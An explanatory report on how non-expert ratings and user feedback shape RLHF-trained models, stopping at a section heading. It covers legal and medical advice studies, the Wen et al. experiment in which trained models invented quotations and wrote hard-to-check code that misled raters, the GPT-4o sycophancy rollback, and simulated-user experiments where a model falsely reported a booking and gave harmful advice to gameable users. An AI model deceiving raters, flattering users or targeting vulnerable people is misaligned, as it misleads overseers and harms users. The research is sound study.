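### Lawyers against ChatGPT

People judging legal advice show a similar preference. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) used 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real ones from an online forum. Three lawyers answered the questions in their own fields, and ChatGPT answered all 18. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on each piece of advice, from 1 to 9.

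In the first experiment, 50 people who did not know the source rated ChatGPT's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' advice 6.74. In a second experiment, 78 new participants also rated ChatGPT's advice higher, but by a smaller margin (7.08 against 6.82). When another 50 people knew which advice came from a lawyer, the gap was only 0.12 (7.42 against 7.30).

A third experiment asked 110 people to tell ChatGPT's advice from the lawyers'. They did better than chance, but "not by very much", the researchers say in an article for Stuff. In medicine, by contrast, people did about as well as chance. The legal result suggests that recognising a machine's style does not stop people from finding its advice persuasive. The researchers also report that ChatGPT used more complex language and fewer words than the lawyers.

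Schneiders and colleagues measured confidence in the advice but did not report a grade for its legal accuracy, so their averages cannot show how often people trusted bad advice. In one of their examples, a person asked about a metal fence that the council had rejected because of its colour and material. ChatGPT cited two sections of planning legislation and advised complying with the council. The lawyer replied that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain rules, which limit its height but not its colour or material. The lawyer's exceptions were properties that are listed or lie in a conservation area or national park. Someone who followed ChatGPT's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build.

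Another question cited a "Road Traffic Offenses law", but no law has that name. ChatGPT accepted the name and explained what the law prohibited. The lawyer worked out which act the questioner probably meant and asked, in effect, whether the father in the story had been driving a car at all. ChatGPT's answer may well look more helpful to a lay reader because it doesn't challenge the question.

### Deferring to a machine

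Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and discount evidence against it. It can't explain why people preferred AI advice when they did not know its source. In the studies that named a source, labelling answers as AI did not increase trust in them. In their third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told some participants that a doctor had written all the answers and others that an AI had. Trust in the high-accuracy AI answers averaged 4.55 under the doctor label and 4.10 under the AI label, while the label made no significant difference to trust in the low-accuracy ones. So a smooth answer can persuade people on its own, and deference to machines is a separate risk.

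To measure that risk, researchers need to know what people would have decided without AI advice. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues recorded decisions both with and without it.

In their first study, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that an AI's verdicts were right on ten and wrong on two. Some participants saw only the verdict and the AI's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the important parts of the image, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from a language model. The table shows how much each kind of advice changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

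| Advice | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's university department, gives the effects of written explanations as "about 13%" and "about 21%". These must be percentage points and not shares of the starting accuracy, because only then do they fit the overall gain:

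(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 ≈ 7.7

People lost 14.6 points when the AI gave a wrong verdict without an explanation, about two thirds of the total loss, and another 6.5 points when the verdict came with a written explanation. The additional loss was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin. When the AI was wrong, explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that users became more confident in their wrong answers and found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

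The explanations rarely included anything made up. In one case the AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the language model's explanation stated that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and a participant could confirm it from the photograph, but could not judge how much it matters or how often harmless moles have it too. Leike and colleagues had hoped that explanations would make answers easier to check, but this one gave participants no way to check the diagnosis.

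Across all the groups, though, the advice raised average lay accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. If the effects in the table stayed the same, advice with a written explanation would improve accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 61% of the time. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would choose the written explanations. Most of the gain came from recognising harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Half of the photographs showed melanomas, so the overall gain implies that accuracy on those, where a missed diagnosis can be fatal, rose by only about one point.

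### What expertise protected

Xu and colleagues describe the 153 primary care physicians in the second study as much more resilient. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, but correct advice helped them a great deal. Written explanations helped them less than a verdict alone, although that difference could be due to chance.

However, the two groups did very different tasks. Lay people chose between two options, so guessing would have made them right half the time. Physicians had to type up to three possible diagnoses, with no list to choose from except an autocomplete that drew on 445 conditions. Without AI advice, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could barely lower their accuracy. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI would have scored zero both times, and the study would have recorded no harm.

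To allow a fairer comparison, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who were more deferential than the physicians by about 7 percentage points after statistical adjustment. They classed participants as deferential if the only cases they got right were ones the AI also got right. This difference is hard to interpret because the definition includes people who would have missed the other cases even without the AI's advice. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay participants had been less accurate than the rest before they saw any advice (65.8% against 72.5%).

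Expertise probably does protect people. The researchers plausibly explain this by saying that a physician can test the AI's reasoning against an existing diagnosis, whereas a lay person uses the reasoning to form an opinion. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* adds some support from specialists. Its 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's verdict alone and 82.7% when explanations came with it. But 20 of them did worse with the explanations, so training doesn't guarantee that an explanation will help.

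Physicians also deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before giving their own. Among those who received written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher. For lay people the average increase was 8.4 points and could have been due to chance. Seeing the AI's answer first affected who followed its mistakes, but final accuracy was about the same in either order.

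An RLHF rater normally reads the model's answer before forming a view of the question. A developer hiring doctors as raters could ask them to write down their own diagnosis first, as OpenAI once had contractors write down what a summary meant before they saw the original post. This would take longer and so cost more.

### From taking advice to rating it

None of these researchers used their participants' judgements to train a model. Most of the participants were playing patients or clients, and they worked quickly. In the first law experiment, half of them finished within about 15 minutes, or roughly 45 seconds for each of the 20 items. A trained rater may have detailed instructions, a search engine and more time. With an hour to read the planning rules, such a rater might discover that the advice about the fence was doubtful.

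Hosking's crowdworkers come closest to real raters. They were told to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, but they still missed most of the errors. They earned 60 pence for checking two answers, and the typical hourly pay of more than £13 implies that they spent under three minutes on each pair. The experiment therefore tested people who could look things up but had a financial reason not to. Neither it nor the medical studies can show how lay people would do with enough time.

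Extra time might even do harm with the asymmetrical mole, because a lay rater who checked a medical website would find asymmetry listed as a warning sign and become more certain of the wrong answer.

Shekar's participants also never compared two answers to the same question, which RLHF raters do. If one answer recommends surgery and the other a drainage tube, even a lay rater can see that at least one must be wrong, and can find out which. But comparing answers doesn't reveal a mistake that both make, and the rater then has only style to choose on.

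Training amplifies even a slight preference among raters. Shekar's participants tended to favour the accurate answers, and if that preference is real, it could be enough to make a model more accurate on average. But those answers all came from one model with the same settings, and the accurate and inaccurate ones were similar in length, tone and reading difficulty. When Hosking and colleagues varied the style, their crowdworkers tended to favour the answers with more errors. Style also varies from answer to answer during RLHF.

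## An experiment on whether RLHF teaches models to mislead their raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether training makes errors harder to catch, which the studies of medical and legal advice can't show. In work published in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, they trained language models with RLHF and had people check the models' answers from before and after the training.

Earlier researchers had produced misleading models on purpose, by telling a model to deceive people, training it on malicious examples or building a reward that was easy to exploit. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would learn to mislead people when nobody intended it to, an outcome they called "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended").

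### Three minutes to read, ten to test

To count undetected errors, Wen and colleagues needed tasks with known answers. One was QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words). Three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answer to each question. The model had to choose between the right answer and the most popular wrong one, then argue for its choice. The other task was APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The problems come with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of its problem's tests.

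Each model had 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which was small even then. Llama 2 did the reading task and DeepSeek-Coder did the programming task. Both first learned to imitate examples, then went through RLHF with rewards that approximated human judgement in three different ways.

The reading task had two reward models. The "task-specific" one was trained on the verdicts of people who had judged arguments about QuALITY questions with no time limit. The "general" one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, compare answers from two models and pick the better one. No large collection of ratings existed for APPS, so the researchers first watched people check programs and found that they ran an average of 2.4 simple tests on each. The programming reward therefore depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem.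 This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between raters. The correlation between actual correctness and raters' verdicts was lower, at 0.49.

The researchers then hired people to judge the finished models. They recruited 35 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question with access to the passage. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The raters judged both models' outputs on 250 questions for each task, without knowing which model had produced each output.

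These raters had better reasons to be careful than Hosking's crowdworkers. Wen and colleagues started with 45 readers and 20 programmers and dropped those who did badly or cheated in training. Readers earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one.

### More approval without more correct answers

Raters approved more answers after RLHF in all three settings, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The raters also made more mistakes.

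| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. The false positive rates cover only questions that both models got wrong. Otherwise, the rate could have risen because training fixed the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones, without making any particular mistake more convincing.

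For the general reward, Wen and colleagues also give the change in correctness, a fall of 1.8 points. That is enough to work out where the extra approval went. Approval minus correctness equals the share of answers that raters wrongly accepted minus the share they wrongly rejected, and the error rate is the sum of those two shares. The share of wrongly accepted answers therefore rose by

(7.4 + 9.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points

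which is nearly all of the 9.4-point rise in approval. A developer who tracked only approval would have reported a clear improvement.

Error rates rose for most raters, not just a few gullible ones. The share was 71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, although with only ten programmers that last increase was barely significant. Raters also did not try less hard with the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes for both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

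As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness instead of an imitation of human judgement. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than in the main experiment. On the reading task, the model's explanations were often unconvincing and left raters unsure. The main results therefore seem to come from flaws in the rewards and not from reinforcement learning itself.

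### How the wrong answers became more convincing

Both reading models invented evidence, but the one trained with RLHF did so more convincingly. Before RLHF, the invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and arguments sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent and their reasoning errors were subtler. For a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong option with invented quotations full of economic statistics. The rater agreed with it, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

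After RLHF, the programming model made fewer of the errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Its wrong programs were also harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on the few tests they wrote themselves, which the programs often passed. In one pair of wrong programs, the one written before RLHF passed 58% of the benchmark's tests and the one written after passed only 33%. Raters caught the first because its clear structure let them see that it had left out a case. They couldn't follow the second, so they wrote three tests, and it passed all of them.

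The researchers also tried to identify wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model's programs.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of the result comes from major bugs in the training setup. When they re-ran the experiment's code for the reading task with the general reward, they at first got the same pattern, with the reward rising and accuracy slipping. But each trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5% of the time.

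Chandna and colleagues read the code and found that it gave the reward model the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. Without the story, a reward model cannot distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, and can only score how plausible the argument sounds.

The code gave the language model only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a much stronger model, whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the questions, and it judged that about 88% did not. The language model could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and it gained nothing by trying. The accuracy figures fit this explanation. The original model was right about 52% of the time before RLHF and 50% after, and guessing between two options gives 50%.

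Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these limits. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, even though that model received part of it. Readers could easily take both omissions for shorthand.

They then gave the full story to both models. The story would not fit into Llama 2, which accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the prompts, which now described a checker that marks whether each quotation matches the story. This time reward and accuracy rose together during RLHF, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%.

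That is strong evidence that the missing text kept the original model from learning to answer correctly. In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain in the previous run came from the full story. Accuracy also no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the new prompts were enough to remove the original decline. They did not test the new model and prompts separately, partly because each run with full stories took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. The original decline was less than two points on 250 questions, so its disappearance means little.

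The replication covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. It tested for reward hacking (raising the training score without doing the intended task better) by checking whether accuracy fell while the reward rose. That does not address the most worrying part of the original result, that people accepted more of the wrong answers. A model can become more accurate overall while its wrong answers become more convincing.

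Suppose, for example, that accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as in the new run, while the false positive rate rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original human study. The share of all answers that are wrong and accepted would fall from about 24% to 20%, but a person checking any particular wrong answer would be much less likely to catch the error. Without a second human study, nobody knows whether this happened in the corrected setup.

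The programming result is less in doubt. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. They did not retrain this model, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. They also agree that, in general, training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that deployed systems trained on user feedback have already done so.

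### The reply

An online version of the critique, posted on 1 December 2025, included a response from Wen and colleagues, who said the flaws in the reward models were an intrinsic part of the design. They described the experiment as a "model organism", a system built to show a particular failing so that researchers can study it. They said they had not told the model to deceive anyone, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that most rewards can be exploited, including those learned from ordinary human preferences, and that using an exploitable reward does not make the resulting behaviour intentional.

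The researchers defended leaving out the story as a way to imitate hurried raters, who cannot check every claim against a long article. They also said that popular training software commonly shortens inputs. Leading laboratories may be able to afford long inputs, but many smaller companies cannot.

The comparison with hurried raters is only partly convincing. At an ordinary reading speed, three minutes is enough to read about a fifth of a QuALITY passage, so the raters missed a lot. But before RLHF they were right 57% to 59% of the time. Training can amplify a small advantage like that into a large improvement, as the arithmetic in the first section showed, whereas a reward model without the story has almost no advantage to amplify. A reward model given part of the story, or all of it with some noise added to its judgements, would have imitated a hurried rater better.

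However, the raters' small advantage did not last after RLHF. The same people were then right only 42% of the time with the task-specific reward and 52% with the general one, even though they had the passage. The model had learned to persuade a judge that did not have the passage, and its arguments also persuaded people who had it but too little time to use it. Wen and colleagues make a similar point in their reply, and the critique does not refute it. It remains unclear whether training a model on hurried readers' own ratings would have reduced or increased their advantage.

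### Knowledge, time and evidence

We can learn little about expertise from the reading result, because the questions require no professional training and people with enough time had already settled the right answers. Evidence was missing during training, and people had little time to judge the results.

The programming raters had relevant skills and could see and run the whole program, but they were short of time for difficult problems, and the reward copied their habit of running a couple of easy tests. This result is therefore mainly about limited checking, though a professional programmer might have thought of better tests. The reward was also a fixed rule, so no human ratings went into the training. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare raters of different ability, so neither task shows how much expertise would have helped.

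Even so, the reading experiment resembles the problem with lay raters in one way. A person with no medical knowledge who rates advice about a drug is in much the same position as a reward model that hasn't been given the story. Both can judge only how the answer sounds.

But in the original experiment, the language model usually didn't have the answer either. Current chatbots can often give the correct medical answer when the rater doesn't know it, and neither team tested that combination.

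| | Reward model without the story | Reward model with the full story |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with a short extract | Original experiment: accuracy about 52% → 50% | Not tested |
| Language model with the full story | Not tested | Critics' re-run: 49% → 72% |

The lower left cell is the closest to a knowledgeable model with lay raters. The model might stay accurate because true answers are easier to argue for, or because nothing in the reward favours false ones. Or it might drift towards whichever answer makes the more persuasive case. The re-run does not help decide between these outcomes because its reward model could check the argument against the story.

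In another OpenAI experiment, the checkers had all the evidence but limited ability. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to solve primary-school maths problems in two roles. It earned rewards for convincing a smaller model, with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and wrong ones in the "sneaky" role. As training went on, people working under time limits judged the helpful solutions more accurately but caught fewer errors in the sneaky ones, even though the solutions showed every step.

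This shows that training against a weak checker can produce errors that people also miss, even when no evidence is missing. But Kirchner and colleagues deliberately rewarded deception, so they did not show that it arises by accident. They also found that training for correct answers alone made solutions harder for people to check. In Wen's control experiment, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they judged programs from a model trained on true correctness. Rewarding correctness may therefore not be enough to keep a model's work checkable, at least in some subjects.

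More recent evidence is consistent with this concern but does not prove it. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked openly available models at different stages of training 900 questions about US case law, scientific papers and medical research. Citation fabrication rose from 4.8% in models with only the first stage of training to 56.7% in models with later stages. Asking for sources also sharply increased fabrication in the models with later stages of training, but not in those with only the first.

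A rater who doesn't look up the references might well reward this. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on the surface features of citations, with no information about whether the works existed. It preferred the later models' answers 86% of the time, largely because those answers cited more works. However, the models may simply have been following the instruction to provide sources. Fabrication also did not rise most where Naboulsi had predicted the temptation would be greatest. As Naboulsi concludes, only an experiment that changes the reward during training could show that the reward causes fabrication.

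### What would settle it

An experiment on expertise would need a subject that takes professional knowledge to judge, such as drug interactions, and answers that researchers can verify independently. The language model would need to have all the relevant evidence. Four groups could rate the same answers: lay people with little time, lay people with ample time, professionals with little time, and professionals with ample time. Researchers would then train a separate copy of the model on each group's ratings and keep everything else the same.

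New raters, both lay and professional, would judge wrong answers that the model gave to the same questions before and after training, without knowing which version wrote each answer. If errors became harder to catch only in the copies trained on lay ratings, however long the lay raters had taken, lack of knowledge would be the likely cause. If errors became harder to catch only in the copies trained on hurried ratings, the remedy would be to give raters more time. Showing the patient's chart to only some of the raters in every group would separately measure the effect of missing evidence. A copy trained on verified answers would show how much of the change comes from training in general.

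The researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with more than one model and change one thing at a time. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) show how much small choices can affect results. When they re-scored the same model outputs with different automated judges and cut-offs, the measured rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They call for control experiments that could rule out simpler explanations. Fluri, one of the co-authors, is also a critic of the RLHF experiment.

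Most of the money would go on professional ratings. Wen and colleagues trained their task-specific reward model on 8,525 judgements. At ten minutes per judgement and Mercor's top rate for radiologists, the same number of professional judgements would cost about $530,000, which is too much for many university groups.

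## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Wen and colleagues paid people to judge answers to other people's questions. AI companies also get free ratings from their customers, who can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button below an answer. In April 2025 OpenAI used these ratings as an extra reward when it trained an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. It described this in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May.

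### Good scores and a few doubts

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including better use of feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores every answer with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight of each signal determines how much it shapes the finished model. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

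Before launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, that these users were also more likely to come back daily.

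Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model at length in what the company calls "vibe checks", said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written principles for its models well, so their expertise was in how a chatbot should behave rather than in medicine or therapy.

The two sources differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. Either way, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh a few people's impressions against favourable numbers. It relied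 on the numbers, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential". More worryingly, OpenAI also found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Sycophancy in this sense goes beyond agreeing with factual mistakes, because a reply with no false statements can still encourage someone to act on a bad idea.

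Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

It is unclear which version that was. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from deeplearning.ai, names one from November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say it was the version from late March 2025, which was also sycophantic. If they are right, the signal added in April can't explain all of ChatGPT's flattery that spring. An update that was live for about four days also can't account for all of the nearly 50 mental health crises the newspaper found among ChatGPT users.

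### Known and suspected causes

OpenAI knew what it had changed, what the tests had shown and how the model behaved afterwards, but it was much less sure which change was responsible for the sycophancy. Its post of 2 May gives an "early assessment" that each change may have contributed. The company believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

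In the post of 29 April, OpenAI sounds more certain and blames too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise report that OpenAI's teams identified the heavy weight on exchanges that users had liked as the "culprit". That is plausible, but neither post reports the clearest test, which would be to train the same update without the thumbs signal and compare the two models.

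Some outside evidence now supports the suspicion about memory. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes research in which stored user profiles made models agree with users more. Random text from made-up conversations had a similar effect on some models, so the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

### Why a user is not a rater

A paid rater loses nothing by preferring an honest answer about a stranger's plan to quit a job and open a café, but the stranger may have been hoping for a yes. Raters also work from instructions, which can tell them to put truthfulness first, and they usually compare at least two answers. A user who gives a thumbs-up is rating a single answer and never sees the franker one the model might have written.

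Users also seldom have a reference to check an answer against, since people tend to ask about things they don't already know. They can rate the answer seconds after reading it, long before a bad investment loses money or an untreated symptom gets worse.

Users know some things that raters don't. Patients know their own symptoms and, a month later, whether the advice helped. A feedback button pressed on the same day records none of this. On 29 April OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, which should capture more of what users know, though people can stay satisfied with advice that harmed them.

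Researchers disagree about how strongly users reward flattery. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed personal conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic model rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict.

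Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, got a different result with 1,500 people and 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. Their ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported what the user was inclined to do. When they prompted a second version to be even more sycophantic, the gap widened to 59 points, and participants found that version less useful and less enjoyable. Advice from the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings on average, apparently because it contained enough information to change their minds.

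These findings are compatible, because one study compared flattery with no flattery and the other compared some flattery with more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be near the level of flattery users like best. If so, training on user approval would make a blunt model more flattering, but only up to that level, which may still be too high for someone deciding whether to see a doctor.

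### Training on simulated users

Averages also hide differences between users, and a model that can tell users apart can learn to treat them differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., ICLR 2025) demonstrated this with simulated users.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained the model towards its best-rated conversations and away from its worst-rated ones. Within a few rounds, it behaved harmfully in all four settings they tested.

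In one setting, the model tried to book a restaurant table, received an error message that the user could not see, and told the user that the booking had succeeded, which earned a good rating. In another, a transplant patient wondered whether to skip a day of the medicine that prevents organ rejection, and the trained model encouraged it. The patient skipped the dose and reported feeling "free and liberated", and the model congratulated them. The simulation gave users a positive experience after a harmful choice, which could raise their later ratings, and each conversation ended before the organ could fail.

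The researchers then made only 2% of users in a therapy-like setting "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model had notes about each user's character, and it learned to give harmful replies to the gameable users and behave normally with the rest. In one pair of tests, a chef confessed to shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised his courage in admitting the problem and offered to explore its causes. When they described him as gullible, it said that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

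If 2% of users are gameable, a developer who read 1,000 of these conversations at random would find about 20 with gameable users. Standard tests would be even less likely to reveal the problem, because at that rate the trained model scored the same on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the benchmark scores, which could give false reassurance. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them.

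Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. It can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the vulnerability into their instructions, so the experiment can't show how many real users would reward harmful advice. It does show that such users can be few if the model can identify them. Memory features may make them easier to identify, and OpenAI's April 2025 changes included memory.

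### New launch checks and later models

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches over qualitative warnings even when A/B test results were good. That rule would have stopped the April update if the testers' doubts had counted as such a warning. OpenAI also planned to give hands-on testing more weight in launch decisions and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch.

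OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users.

Part of this improvement could come from the model learning what the scorer notices. The commentary *GPT-5s are alive* welcomes the change as a large short-term improvement, but argues that training against visible sycophancy may eventually make it subtler and more dangerous. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit of chatbots, found less sycophancy in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o, but substantial levels of harmful behaviour even in updated models.

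Some users missed the old personality, and OpenAI soon made GPT-5 warmer. In an announcement quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, the company said that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

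Sycophancy is still common in the models of late 2026. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight of them in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing for agreement. The models failed between 26% and 64% of the time, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra near the bottom at 27%. The researchers favoured scenarios that one of the eight, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had failed, so these rates probably overstate how common sycophancy is in ordinary use. The models gave way about as often when the stakes were serious as when they were trivial. Almost all the failures (94%) came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed them.

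Researchers disagree about whether models' tendency to agree with the user is growing. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their chatbot with 54 other models and found no clear change over time. In the Russian magazine TechInsider, Gubailovsky (2026) reports that Stanford researchers repeated published tests of 50 model behaviours on 20 models released since mid-2024. Nearly half of the behaviours had practically vanished, but the tendency to agree with the user had grown stronger.

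### Was the weighting to blame?

There is a good case that the April failure is only weak evidence against non-expert feedback, because the thumbs data was useful but OpenAI gave it too much weight, and a proper sycophancy test would have caught the problem. As OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and GPT-5 became less sycophantic after the company added a reward aimed at the problem. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

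Removing user feedback would not have fully eliminated sycophancy either. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 versions of open models from successive stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent after the first stage, but appeared in every version with later training. Those later stages include learning from example answers, which uses no ratings.

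Ordinary users also noticed the flattery within two days of the full rollout. They could describe the problem and share examples, whereas the A/B test recorded only ratings and usage figures. OpenAI also measured success in that test partly by the same kind of approval it had used in training, a weakness that Ziegler and colleagues had warned about in 2019.

The weighting argument works for flattery because flattery can show up in other signals. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point higher on user approval and 1 point lower on OpenAI's other signals. Before training, the model gives that answer 10% of the time, and β is 0.25, as in the earlier examples. The table shows how often it gives that answer after training, for different shares of the total weight on user approval.

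| Other reward signals | 30% weight on users | 60% weight on users |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the answer down by 1 | 2% | 20% |
| Cannot see anything wrong with it | 27% | 55% |

In the top row, changing the weights makes the error rise instead of fall, which is roughly what OpenAI thinks happened. In the bottom row, the bad answer becomes more common at either weight. Lowering the weight slows the increase, but only a signal that detects the error can reverse it.

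The training correction that Shapira and colleagues propose also requires someone who can identify when the model is agreeing with the user's stance, because it keeps the model as close as possible to the normally trained one while preventing any rise in that agreement. A model designer can usually identify it by reading the conversation. But it takes clinical knowledge to recognise that a warm, sensible-sounding reply is wrong for a person with psychosis. OpenAI had consulted more than 170 mental health experts by October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

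## Training strong models on weak models' labels

Training can copy or amplify raters' mistakes, but a capable model may already have the knowledge its raters lack, since it has processed far more medical and legal text than any lay person could read. In that case, the labels only have to show the model that its task is to give correct medical answers, and labels that are mostly right might be enough for that. The model could then answer correctly even on questions that the raters got wrong.

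### A small model in place of the non-expert

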